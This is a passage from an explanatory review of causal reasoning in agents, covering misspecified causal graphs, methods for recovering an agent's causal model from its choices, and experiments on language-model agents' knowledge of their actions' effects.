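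If one specialist saw nothing and controlled for nothing, the error would disappear, because the other would control for everything that influenced either one's advice. Giving an agent more information can therefore make the whole group worse off. In the simplest version of the model, agents control for exactly the variables they observe. The loss is then zero whenever the agents' sets of variables are nested, meaning that of any two agents, one controls for everything the other does. Whenever the sets are not nested, the loss can be nearly as large as with someone else's data.

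These results assume that everyone has the same preferences. When preferences vary, agents lose something even with nested controls. Suppose 40 percent of students like mathematics and earn well whatever they study, while the other 60 percent never earn well. Every student who likes mathematics picks a mathematical degree. The others would dislike the degree enough to offset half the value of good earnings. If students take the correlation between degree and earnings for an effect, two thirds of those who dislike mathematics choose the degree. Half of the graduates then earn well, so the degree's apparent benefit exactly offsets the dislike. The average loss across all students is 0.2 times the value of good earnings, and Spiegler shows that in this setting it cannot exceed 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, however strong the dislike. If more of the others enrolled, the degree would look less profitable.

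### Whether the agent would notice

An obvious objection is that a sensible agent would see that its graph does not fit and replace it. The dieter's record does contain the evidence. When it takes the supplement half the time, its fitted graph and the facts compare like this:

| Supplement | Symptom | Healthy, according to the graph | Healthy in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken | No | 67% | 50% |
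| Not taken | No | 67% | 100% |
| Not taken | Yes | 0% | 0% |

If an agent gave the true graph some prior weight and knew the probabilities under both graphs, the odds would shift towards the true graph by a factor of 1,000 in about 50 periods. Ambuehl and colleagues acknowledge that the Dieter's Dilemma assumes an agent who holds to its graph dogmatically and never tests it against the record.

A developer who checked only whether the agent's average forecasts came true would miss the problem. The dieter's graph correctly predicts that the dieter will be healthy half the time overall. Spiegler (2020), in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, proves that an agent's average estimates are right for every true distribution if and only if its graph links every pair of variables shown as causes of a third. The dieter's graph meets this condition because it is a chain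 in which no variable has two causes.

The evidence may also be missing from the data. The working paper describes a hypothetical agent with two large sets of records, one covering supplement and symptom and the other symptom and disease, so no record covers both supplement and disease. The agent fills each gap by drawing a likely value given the symptom, as statisticians often do with missing data. The completed records fit the dieter's chain perfectly because the agent filled the gaps as though the chain were true. A company could create this problem by storing reminders and website visits in one database and visits and purchases in another, with no customer numbers to link them.

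An agent's own behaviour can hide the error too. A buyer might learn how good objects are from its own purchases, instead of assuming average quality, without realising that higher bids attract better objects. With the same values as before, it settles on a bid of about $67, and the objects it buys at that bid are worth $133 to it on average. It makes about $4.40 a round when it could make $5, but its expectations about that bid are correct, so it would discover its mistake only by changing the bid. The buyer who bids $300 makes a far more costly error but would soon notice it, because it expects a profit of $90 a round and is losing money.

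Agents may also ignore variables that matter. Ambuehl and colleagues cite Schwartzstein's theoretical result that people who ignore a variable at first may never learn that it matters, and may become more confident in the variables they do follow. Hanna and others observed this among seaweed farmers.

Experiments with people give the objection some support. In one by Ambuehl and Thysen, participants chose between pairs of causal models and could check them against 18 charts of data. Three fifths of participants consistently rejected the wrong models, and tripling the stakes made no difference. Unlike the dieter, they had explicit alternatives to compare.

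Ambuehl and Huang tested the Dieter's Dilemma. When they changed the probabilities, participants' behaviour moved in the direction that personal equilibrium predicts, but much less than predicted. The chain is the only graph that could lead someone to believe that the action works, and it implies that the action makes no difference once the symptom is fixed. Participants' beliefs violated this implication, and no mixture of graphs fitted their beliefs either. So people do make roughly this kind of error, but apparently not by fitting a fixed graph.

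### From people to programs

Spiegler developed these models to describe consumers, executives and governments, and the experiments also studied people. But the derivations apply to any system that fits a fixed graph to data and acts on the result, because they don't depend on human psychology. A program can do this more faithfully than Ambuehl and Huang's participants did.

Many learned agents have no such fixed graph. A neural network trained to predict health from the supplement alone would predict that it has no effect. The dieter's error becomes possible when designers split the prediction, for instance by training one network to predict website visits from reminders and another to predict purchases from visits. Combining the two networks assumes that reminders affect purchases only through visits. If reminders mostly attract people who look around without buying, the combined system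 will overestimate how much reminders increase purchases, even if each network is accurate on its own data.

The feedback in a personal equilibrium also requires the agent to keep learning from what it does. A model trained once on other people's records and then frozen gets no such feedback, so the results that limit losses from bad controls do not apply to it. Retraining the model regularly on its own logs could make them apply, but several programs that see different inputs and write to the same log could end up like the two analysts.

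Developers can check for the dieter's error more easily in a program than in a person. They need records that each contain the action, the intermediate variable and the outcome, to test whether the action still predicts the outcome among cases with the same intermediate value.

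## Inferring an agent's causal model from its behaviour

When an agent's causal model is spread across the weights of a neural network, a developer has no graph to inspect. The agent's choices still depend on the model, so an observer can change something about the agent's situation and see whether its choices change.

The most basic test of this kind is whether the agent responds to consequences at all. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a lawn sprinkler so that "on" shuts the water off and "off" lets it run. A timer will carry on as before, but a program that learns to keep the grass wet will switch to "off", so the program counts as an agent. The paper uses this definition to derive an algorithm for searching data for agents.

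*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm relies on "mechanism variables", which represent how each ordinary variable responds to its causes, without defining what makes a variable a mechanism. Essentially the same causal model can be drawn with or without them, but the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. An agent can also pass the test with a bad model. Spiegler's dieter has the wrong causal graph, but would still stop buying its supplement if the supplement no longer hid the symptom.

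### The flip-point method

An observer can learn much more by finding the exact point at which the agent's best choice flips. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a 2025 workshop paper, work through an example with two variables, A and B, which are each 0 or 1. The agent picks 0 or 1 without seeing either variable, and scores 1 if its pick equals A. In fact, A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0, and with probability 0.1 when B is 1. The observer doesn't know these numbers, but can tell the agent about any change to the environment and see what it picks:

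1. Tell the agent that B will be set to 0. It picks 0.
2. Tell it that A will be set to 1. It picks 1.
3. Tell it that a lottery will choose between these changes, setting B to 0 with probability q and otherwise setting A to 1. Vary q until the pick flips.

Under the lottery, A can be 0 only if the first change is drawn, so its probability of being 0 is 0.7q. The agent is indifferent when this equals 1/2, which happens at q = 5/7. The observer sees the flip at 5/7 and works backwards:

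P(A = 0 | do(B = 0)) = (1/2) / (5/7) = 0.7

When B is set to 1 instead, the agent picks 1. If this change is mixed with one that sets A to 0, the agent's choice flips at q = 5/9, so A is 1 with probability 0.9. The probability that A is 0 falls from 0.7 to 0.1 when B changes from 0 to 1, which shows that B affects A. Ceriscioli and Mohan estimate the flip point by trying random values of q. Halving the remaining interval each time would locate it to within 0.001 in ten questions.

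The observer has to know the agent's payoffs, because getting them wrong also leads to wrong conclusions about the agent's beliefs. For example, if the agent valued a correct 0 twice as much as a correct 1, a flip at 5/7 would mean that the probability was about 0.47 instead of 0.7.

### Adapting to every shift

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) use flip points to prove that, for almost all tasks meeting two conditions, an agent's optimal policies under a set of shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of its payoff. The set includes all shifts that change a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to 1 or swapping its 0s and 1s, and all lotteries over such shifts. Richens and Everitt describe each task with a causal influence diagram and assume that its variables include all common causes, though the agent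 need not observe them all.

One condition is that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves. As *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* points out, if one decision were best in every case, the agent would never change it, so its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The other condition is that the agent's decision does not affect the environment.

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition behind the theorem by working backwards from the payoff. To keep its payoff high under every disturbance, an agent must take account of whatever directly affects the payoff, then whatever affects those things, and so on. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. An agent that maximises the average has no reason to respond to that variable.

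A second theorem covers slightly suboptimal agents. If an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, an observer can recover an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the example with A and B, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might flip anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the observer could estimate the true value of 0.7 as anything from 0.67 to 0.74. With a regret of up to 0.2, the estimate could range from 0.58 to 0.88. The recovered graph may then miss arrows that represent weak effects.

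Richens and Everitt also recovered approximate models in simulation, using 1,000 random environments with a two-way decision and two hidden binary variables. They measured how the errors in the graph and the probabilities varied with the permitted regret. The environments were tiny, so the simulations illustrate the theorem but don't show that the method would work on a large system.

A third theorem gives the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these shifts. Learning to adapt and learning the causal model therefore require the same information.

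Suppose a classifier learns to predict a disease from a symptom. Its training records are consistent with the disease causing the symptom and with the symptom causing the disease, but these two causal models call for different predictions when a drug suppresses the symptom. A classifier that handled every such shift correctly would have identified the causal direction. If the training data and built-in assumptions leave that direction open, no training method can guarantee such a classifier. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem within the learning problem. Unlabelled cases from the shifted environments could help solve it, because they may show whether a change in the disease also changes the symptom.

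### The agent's own effects

The assumption that the decision does not affect the environment rules out most of what an agent would need to know about its own actions. The agent's choice can affect its payoff directly, as a correct guess does, but it can't change anything else that affects the payoff. The assumption suits classification and prediction but excludes the Markov decision processes used in reinforcement learning.

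In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment, and must sort them by risk without retraining. To do this well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. But sorting patients does not change their health, so the theorem doesn't show that the doctor knows what their own prescriptions would do, except where these resemble the treatments covered by the shifts. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to agents that affect their environment, because they had ruled these out mainly to simplify their proofs.

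*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves such an extension for mediated tasks, in which the action affects the payoff by changing the environment. It also gives an algorithm that elicits the causal model from an agent's optimal policies and can use existing causal knowledge.

In the workshop version, the algorithm requires the observer to already know which variables are directly linked to the decision, how those variables are linked to one another, and the probabilities of each variable that the decision directly affects. In the full version of the example with A and B, the agent's pick also affects B. The flip points reveal the arrow from B to A but not the arrow from the pick to B, which the observer knows in advance.

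One diagram in the workshop paper shows a sprinkler controller that knows the month. The month affects the rain, and both the rain and the sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. The observer would have to supply the chance of wet grass for every combination of sprinkler and rain, and the algorithm would return the chance of rain in each month. The observer would therefore already need to know the sprinkler's effect, which is what the caretaker's successor most needed to learn. Ceriscioli (2026) notes in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that what an observer can identify depends on the kind of task, the agent's abilities and the causal knowledge available beforehand.

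When the agent acts repeatedly, the workshop version requires the observer to supply only the immediate effects of the agent's actions. It treats the agent's previous action as an ordinary variable, so the observer can ask what the agent would do today if someone had turned the sprinkler on yesterday. The answers reveal effects that take at least one time step. Which effects count as immediate depends on the designer's choice of time step. If grass gets wet an hour after watering, the effect is delayed in an hourly model but immediate in a monthly one.

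This version also assumes that effects stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season. An observer who examined only two consecutive rainy days would conclude that irrigation does not affect soil moisture. Repeating the procedure in each season would correct this if the agent also acts optimally in each season.

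The algorithm has no practical version yet. It needs an optimal policy for every lottery over shifts, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty binary variables already have over a million combinations of values. In an April 2026 interview with AIhub, *Causal models for decision systems*, Ceriscioli said that the algorithm served a mainly theoretical purpose, but that a scalable one should be possible. One hoped-for use is to extract what a well-trained rover has learned about its surroundings and transfer it to a drone working in the same place.

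### Competence at many goals

An observer can also vary the agent's goal rather than its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept goals with several steps, such as "reach the engineer, then report the fault". The agent sees the full state of its world, which has finitely many states, and it can get from any state to any other. The paper uses the agent's choices to recover the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that doing a in state s leads to state s′. Unlike Richens and Everitt's theorem, this result is directly about the agent's own actions.

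The method uses goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a particularly explicit version. Suppose a robot's attempts to grasp a cup succeed 70 percent of the time. The robot must press one of two buttons and then make 100 attempts. It achieves its goal if it presses the left button and at most k attempts succeed, or if it presses the right button and more than k succeed. A robot that always makes the better bet presses the right button for every k up to 69 and the left button from 70 onwards. An observer who knows only where the robot switches can infer that its chance of success is about 70 percent.

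For agents that sometimes fail, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.7, if an agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best one on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. If it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, the limit rises to 0.20, but with goals of up to 1,001 steps it falls to 0.06. So even an agent that usually fails at very long goals must carry accurate information about its world, provided it achieves them at a reasonable fraction of the best possible rate.

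The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action causes a disaster once in 1,000 tries, the limit on the error is about 0.005 for the agent with 101-step goals and a 10 percent failure rate. The agent could stay within that limit while behaving as if the disaster were impossible. Competence at ordinary goals is therefore poor evidence that an agent knows about the rare, severe effects that would make a trial dangerous.

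Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, an observer can't recover the transition probabilities from its choices, not even partially. This holds even if the agent is optimal, because it only has to know which action is best for the next step. An agent that plans several steps ahead has to weigh probabilities against one another.

An experiment tested recovery in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on records of random actions. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length an agent could handle. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the recovered models were still accurate on average. This is encouraging for work with imperfect agents, though the environment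 was small, fully visible and unchanging.

The recovered probabilities do not give a complete causal graph. Suppose the shop's agent is good at using reminders to bring about any combination of website visits and purchases. Its choices can reveal how reminders change both, but not whether visits cause purchases or purchases cause visits within the same time step. As Richens and colleagues point out, pursuing new goals in a familiar environment therefore requires less causal knowledge than adapting to every change in that environment.

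### Average performance and hidden states

Nayebi replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure with a limit on its average regret, and allows the agent to choose at random. The proof works because a wrong bet adds more regret when the odds are lopsided. If one bet wins 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, an average regret of 3 percent means the agent picks the wrong bet only 4 percent of the time. If the odds are 51 to 49, the agent can pick the wrong bet more than three quarters of the time with the same regret. Choices between nearly equal bets therefore provide little information, and the estimate has to rely on the other choices.

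The result is causal only under the further assumption that choosing an action amounts to intervening on it. Nayebi states this assumption explicitly and adds any gap between P(s′ | s, a) and P(s′ | s, do(a)) to the error. In the greedy casino, ordinary gamblers won 15 percent of their plays on each machine, while players assigned a machine at random won 30 percent, a gap of 0.15. Observing an agent's successful choices does not rule out such a gap. The assumption is reasonable in a fully observed environment, because the agent sees everything that could influence both its action and the result.

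Nayebi also proves that even exactly correct transition probabilities do not generally determine counterfactuals. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients. The same patients might respond to both, or each patient might respond to exactly one. An agent that gives each patient a single treatment would make the same choices in both cases. But when one treatment fails, the other would also have failed if the same patients respond to both, and would have worked if each patient responds to exactly one. To tell whether the other treatment would have worked, the agent needs a model of what makes individual patients respond, as well as each treatment's chance of success.

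When the agent cannot see the full state, simple bets reveal less. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.7 and one that gives it 0.9 will both bet that it happens. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance until the agent switches. The first agent switches at 0.7 and the second at 0.9. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. The method recovers the agent's predictions of what it would observe after a given series of actions, but does not by itself identify the hidden states behind those observations.

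### When the agent is wrong

These theorems recover facts about the environment because they assume that the agent performs well in it. Without that assumption, the same procedure may recover the agent's mistakes. For example, a dieter that has used its supplement in half of all past periods will buy it at any cost up to a third of the harm of the disease. An observer who assumed the dieter was competent would conclude that the supplement raises the chance of good health by a third, although it has no effect.

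An observer who wants to know the agent's beliefs can instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm then returns that model, whether or not it is true. This would help find errors like the dieter's. But the observer has to know that the agent plans well, because bad planning with a correct model can produce the same behaviour as good planning with a wrong one.

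The agent must also be observed under enough different conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical system that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of each on its usual patients. It is about to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. They construct two causal models that agree about the usual patients and disagree about the new ones:

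| Patients and model | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would give the new patients treatment 1, and a system with the second would give them treatment 0. The developers could not work out which treatment to expect by watching the system treat more of its usual patients, even if they could see every outcome.

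Sometimes the developers can rule out a choice anyway. Suppose 90 percent of the usual patients already had healthy blood pressure. With treatment 1, 80 percent of all patients had healthy blood pressure and a good outcome. With treatment 0, 60 percent had healthy blood pressure and a bad outcome. For patients on the drug, treatment 1 must succeed at least 80 percent of the time and treatment 0 at most 40 percent, so any system that correctly predicts the effects on its usual patients and maximises good outcomes will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for drawing such conclusions, which is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in the old environment.

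### Having a model or behaving as if one had it

Sceptics can object that an agent may behave as if it had a causal model without having one. Classical theorems in decision theory show that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as though it were maximising expected utility with some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues accept that these theorems do not show what the agent has learned. Even an agent that acts at random might fit some combination of beliefs and goals. They make a similar complaint about the "good regulator" theorem of 1970. It is often summarised as showing that anything that controls a system must be a model of it, but a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a model in that theorem.

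The paper's own result is harder to dismiss because it recovers the environment's actual probabilities, not just beliefs that fit the agent's choices. An agent could not reliably make the right bets for every k unless its policy contained information about the true odds. But the paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or establish what the agent knows in a deeper sense.

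An agent's behaviour can reveal a causal graph even if the agent does not compute with one. A designer who knew the graph could work out the best action for every shift and every observation, and store the answers in a lookup table. The flip points of a program using that table would reveal the graph perfectly, but the program would only be looking up entries, because the designer had already done the causal reasoning when compiling the table. This does not affect predictions of what the program does in situations the table covers. In other situations the program has no answer, while a program that computes with a graph may have one.

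Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track distinctions its tasks never test. Success on shifts or graphs absent from an agent's training is therefore better evidence of a reusable model than further success on familiar ones. Lampinen and colleagues' agents passed such a test when they worked out unfamiliar graphs by experiment, which they could not have done from a table of past answers.

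## What language-model agents know about the effects of their actions

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next command. The agent learns the effects of its commands from its training text, from practice, and from the record of the current task, rather than from a causal graph that someone gives it.

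### Text, practice and the current record

A language model first learns to predict text that other people wrote. Most of this text is observational data, though reports of experiments add some interventional data. It mostly describes what happens when people act. For example, it contains a lot about watering lawns but little about what happens when a given program sends a given command to a sprinkler. Developers often add demonstrations of good work, but these also record someone else's choices.

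Next, the model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. By Schulte and Poupart's argument, these attempts give interventional data as long as training keeps all the text the model was reading when it chose each command. But the rewards only make successful commands more likely; they don't directly train the model to predict what a command will do.

During a task, the agent's weights stay fixed, but the record it reads grows. Its own commands and their results are interventional data, unlike any predecessor's log in the same record. A model trained to predict text is still prone to self-delusion, which means treating its own commands as evidence about the world when it reads them.

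Experiments on language-model agents can test what they know about causes in the world or about the effects of their own next command. An agent may understand how locks work and still try to open a locked door without noticing that it has no key.

### Finding out which objects activate a machine

In 2000 the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced a test of causal learning for children. A machine lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. One blicket is enough under an "any" rule, while an "all" rule requires every blicket to be on the machine at once.

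GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a text game in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. The agent moves one object at a time on or off the machine, for up to 32 steps, and then says which objects are blickets. There are always two blickets. Counting every possible set of blickets under each rule gives 32 hypotheses with four objects and 512 with eight.

One sample log, with three objects and an "all" rule, shows how the evidence accumulates:

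| Objects on the machine | Light |
|---|---|
| 0 | Off |
| 0 and 1 | Off |
| 0, 1 and 2 | On |
| 1 and 2 | On |
| 2 | Off |

After four moves, either object 2 works alone or objects 1 and 2 work together, and the fifth move determines which. The agent in the log then made five more moves, from which it could learn nothing.

The models, from 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. They did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule. A program that always made the most informative move solved every game under both rules in about the same number of moves, so the "all" rule is not harder in itself. Some models at times eliminated hypotheses more slowly than random moves would have. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models that program's moves and results, their answers under the "all" rule improved, but only DeepSeek-R1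 came close to a perfect score. So most of the models both explored badly and drew wrong conclusions from good data.

Adults have a similar bias. In an older experiment, people first saw a machine that needed several objects together to light up. They then saw new objects on the same machine. Object A did nothing alone, A and C together lit it up, and nobody tried C alone. Four-year-olds tended to assume that the machine still needed a combination, so they called A a blicket, meaning an object that helps light the machine. Adults and most of the language models tended not to. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models inherited this bias from text written by adults.

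If so, models inherit only some human habits of causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 11 judgments about two causes of a single effect. When people learned that one cause was present, they typically lowered their belief in the other too little. Most models did not share this bias. They followed stricter rules than people, who seemed to allow for causes the question had not mentioned.

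GX-Chen and colleagues found a remedy that changes what the agent assumes before it sees any data, without changing the model's weights. They had the model write many possible rules as short programs, removed duplicates, and gave the remaining rules equal weight. The agent then chose moves to eliminate as many rules as possible. With enough rules to start from, it did as well under "all" as under "any".

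Newer models need less help. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a four-object version to adults and six models, who all chose their own tests. To succeed, they had to identify both the objects and the rule:

| Who explored | Solved under the "all" rule | Solved under the "any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
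| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. When it succeeded under the "all" rule, it used about ten tests, while successful adults used about eleven. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remain below top human performance, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The 2025 result therefore no longer holds for GPT-5 with four objects, though weaker models still show the gap. Samiei and colleagues did not test the eight-object game, where the earlier models struggled most.

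In another condition, people planned their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. Under the "all" rule, 12 percent of them identified the right objects, compared with 69 percent of those who saw their own results and 45 percent of those who just watched. An agent whose log matched commands to the wrong results might have the same trouble.

All these games test what an agent knows about cause and effect in the world. They test little of what it knows about the effects of its own actions, because a command to put an object on the machine always works and the game confirms that it did.

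### Imagining an action before taking it

Before choosing an action, many agents now use a language model to write a short prediction of each candidate's result. The same model then scores the candidates using those predictions. One such method, WebDreamer, raised a web agent's success rate from 26 to 37 percent. Developers usually credit these gains to the model's knowledge of its environment.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested whether the predictions tell the agent anything new. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds, heats, cleans and moves household objects. At each of 1,590 decisions, a model scored four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment, and a planning program worked out which was best. The experimenters changed only the note beside each action. The models chose a best action this often:

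| Note beside each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Its predictions, shuffled among the actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models used the notes, since true notes raised their accuracy and shuffled ones lowered it. Their own predictions had almost no effect on accuracy.

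In one case, Llama's agent was standing at a garbage can that held a CD it needed. Without notes, it correctly gave its highest score, 7.34, to taking the CD. Asked to imagine going to the garbage can, where it already was, it described arriving and finding the CD, although the true result was "Nothing happens." The imagined result raised the useless move's score from 6.82 to 7.47, making it the highest-scoring action.

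The most important thing for a prediction to get right was whether the action was possible. Llama described 86 percent of the impossible actions as succeeding. Qwen and Gemma did so only about a quarter of the time, but they mostly predicted failure for impossible actions that they already scored lowest. Llama's accuracy was 72.6 percent when given Qwen's predictions and 66.5 percent when given its own.

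The gap between a model's own predictions and the true results overstates how much the larger models, Qwen and Gemma, still had to learn about their actions. Much of the benefit of seeing a true result came from facts no agent could foresee, such as what was in a closed drawer. When Chen and Chen hid newly visible objects and showed only whether and how the action worked, the gain fell from about 8 points to about 2.5 for the larger models, and from 11.0 to 7.2 for Llama. On this test, Llama lacked important knowledge of its actions' effects, while the larger models already had most of what they could use.

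Over whole games, however, imagining did help. Qwen solved 81.3 percent of 134 new games when it scored actions without notes and 90.3 percent with its own predictions, about as many as with true results (88.8 percent). Yet when it went to a new place because it had predicted that the target would be there, it was right only 32 percent of the time. With notes that only repeated what it had last seen at each place, it solved 87.3 percent of the games. Chen and Chen conclude that a prediction helps by putting what the agent already knows next to the relevant action, so the agent doesn't have to search a long history for it.

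The evidence for that explanation is weaker for Gemma. Its own predictions added 6.0 points over whole games, but repeating past observations added only 1.5, which could be chance. A hit rate of 32 percent is still twice the 16 percent that Qwen's agent managed on first visits without notes, so its predictions contained real knowledge of where people keep things.

This experiment directly tests the effects of the agent's own actions, but it used small and medium-sized open models, and Qwen ran without its reasoning mode. A stronger model might know more about which actions will work, in which case it would gain less from being told.

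### Knowing that a move will fail and making it anyway

An agent can also have the right information and not act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. Before each move, the model saw the whole grid but not its earlier moves. In separate sessions, the researchers showed it the same grids and asked questions about them, including whether a given move would hit a wall.

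In 33 positions selected for studying failures, the model's most common answer about a neighbouring wall was right 97 percent of the time. But the researchers describe three decisions in which it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. Anyone who inferred the model's causal beliefs from those choices would conclude that it thought the way was open.

Three cases chosen because they were failures don't show how common this is. The separate questions may also have prompted the model to work out something it never considered when choosing its move.

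For a broader measure, Okcu and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activity. They also estimated from its choices how much it valued each state. If g(s, a) is the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, the belief-action gap is

max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

where a is the action taken and the averages use the beliefs read from the model. The gap is zero if no other action looks better given those beliefs.

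Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned in writing. The beliefs became harder to read after reasoning, when the classifier found the exact position in 13 percent of new states, compared with 35 percent before. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. But part of the drop in the gap may come from the method, because they fitted the values separately for each condition. The fitted values predicted only 29 percent of actions before reasoning and 45 percent after, and a better fit would tend to make the gap smaller even if the model's decision-making had not changed.

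Their experiments on the written reasoning are more convincing. When they combined one grid with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the other grid's move a probability of 60 to 67 percent and its original move only 13 to 17 percent. Adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice nearly always changed its preference, unless the model was very confident. Even at 95 percent confidence or more, the added sentence changed the preference in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed it in about 10 percent.

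So the text the model has just written can influence it more than the grid it is shown. These results concern the effects of the agent's own actions and how it uses what it knows about them. They come from one small model in one kind of grid, and the study doesn't show whether larger models behave the same way.

### Errors that feed on earlier errors

The record of a task also contains the agent's mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether these mistakes make further ones more likely. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no causal knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time.

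A model with a constant 99 percent chance of getting each step right would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Qwen3 32B, the best model in this test, fell below an even chance within 15 turns, and the models' accuracy on individual turns declined as the test went on.

To separate any effect of the record's length from the effect of errors in it, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled a long, correct record almost perfectly, but their accuracy still dropped when the record contained errors.

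Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to continue text in the most likely way. When people write a page with many mistakes, the rest of the text probably contains more, so a good model predicts more. When the model is writing the page itself, it makes the mistakes it predicts. This resembles self-delusion, except that the hidden fact is the writer's reliability.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that training on rewards had taught them to produce correct answers instead of likely text. Another is that the program removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they reasoned about each turn from scratch. Asking models without that training to write out their steps did not solve the problem, and telling models to recheck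 their totals had mixed results. Deleting older turns helped, but this is only practical if the agent won't need them later.

Sinha and colleagues also looked through published failures on more realistic tasks and judged that this pattern fitted about 48 percent of those in ALFWorld, 33 percent in the shopping test WebShop and 20 percent in GAIA, a test of general assistants. These figures are rough because an agent that lacks some fact will also repeat a mistake, whether or not its record influences it.

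So for reasoning models, the finding was already out of date on this task when it appeared. Avoiding errors and recovering from them may still be partly separate abilities. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) found that GPT-5 completed the longest chains of steps and recovered from errors most often, but some smaller models also recovered well, though they completed only moderately long chains.

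### Teaching agents to learn causes

Lampinen and colleagues trained a small transformer to experiment by having it predict an expert's moves. Developers of language-model agents have tried a related method, training the agent to predict its environment. According to Chen and Chen, two recent studies replaced the correct training targets with mismatched or meaningless ones, and much of the improvement remained. Better scores after such training are therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned what its actions do.

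*CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) adds a causal memory to an existing model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in most tests, without changing its weights. After each task, the agent can store claims about what influences what and the conditions under which they held. For a new task, it retrieves relevant claims and combines them with current evidence into a working causal graph. It then uses a separate tool to list rival graphs and suggest observations that would distinguish them.

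The memory keeps a score L for each causal relationship, starting from a prior value h. Each supporting claim adds a weight and each contradicting claim subtracts one, and the probability that the relationship holds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

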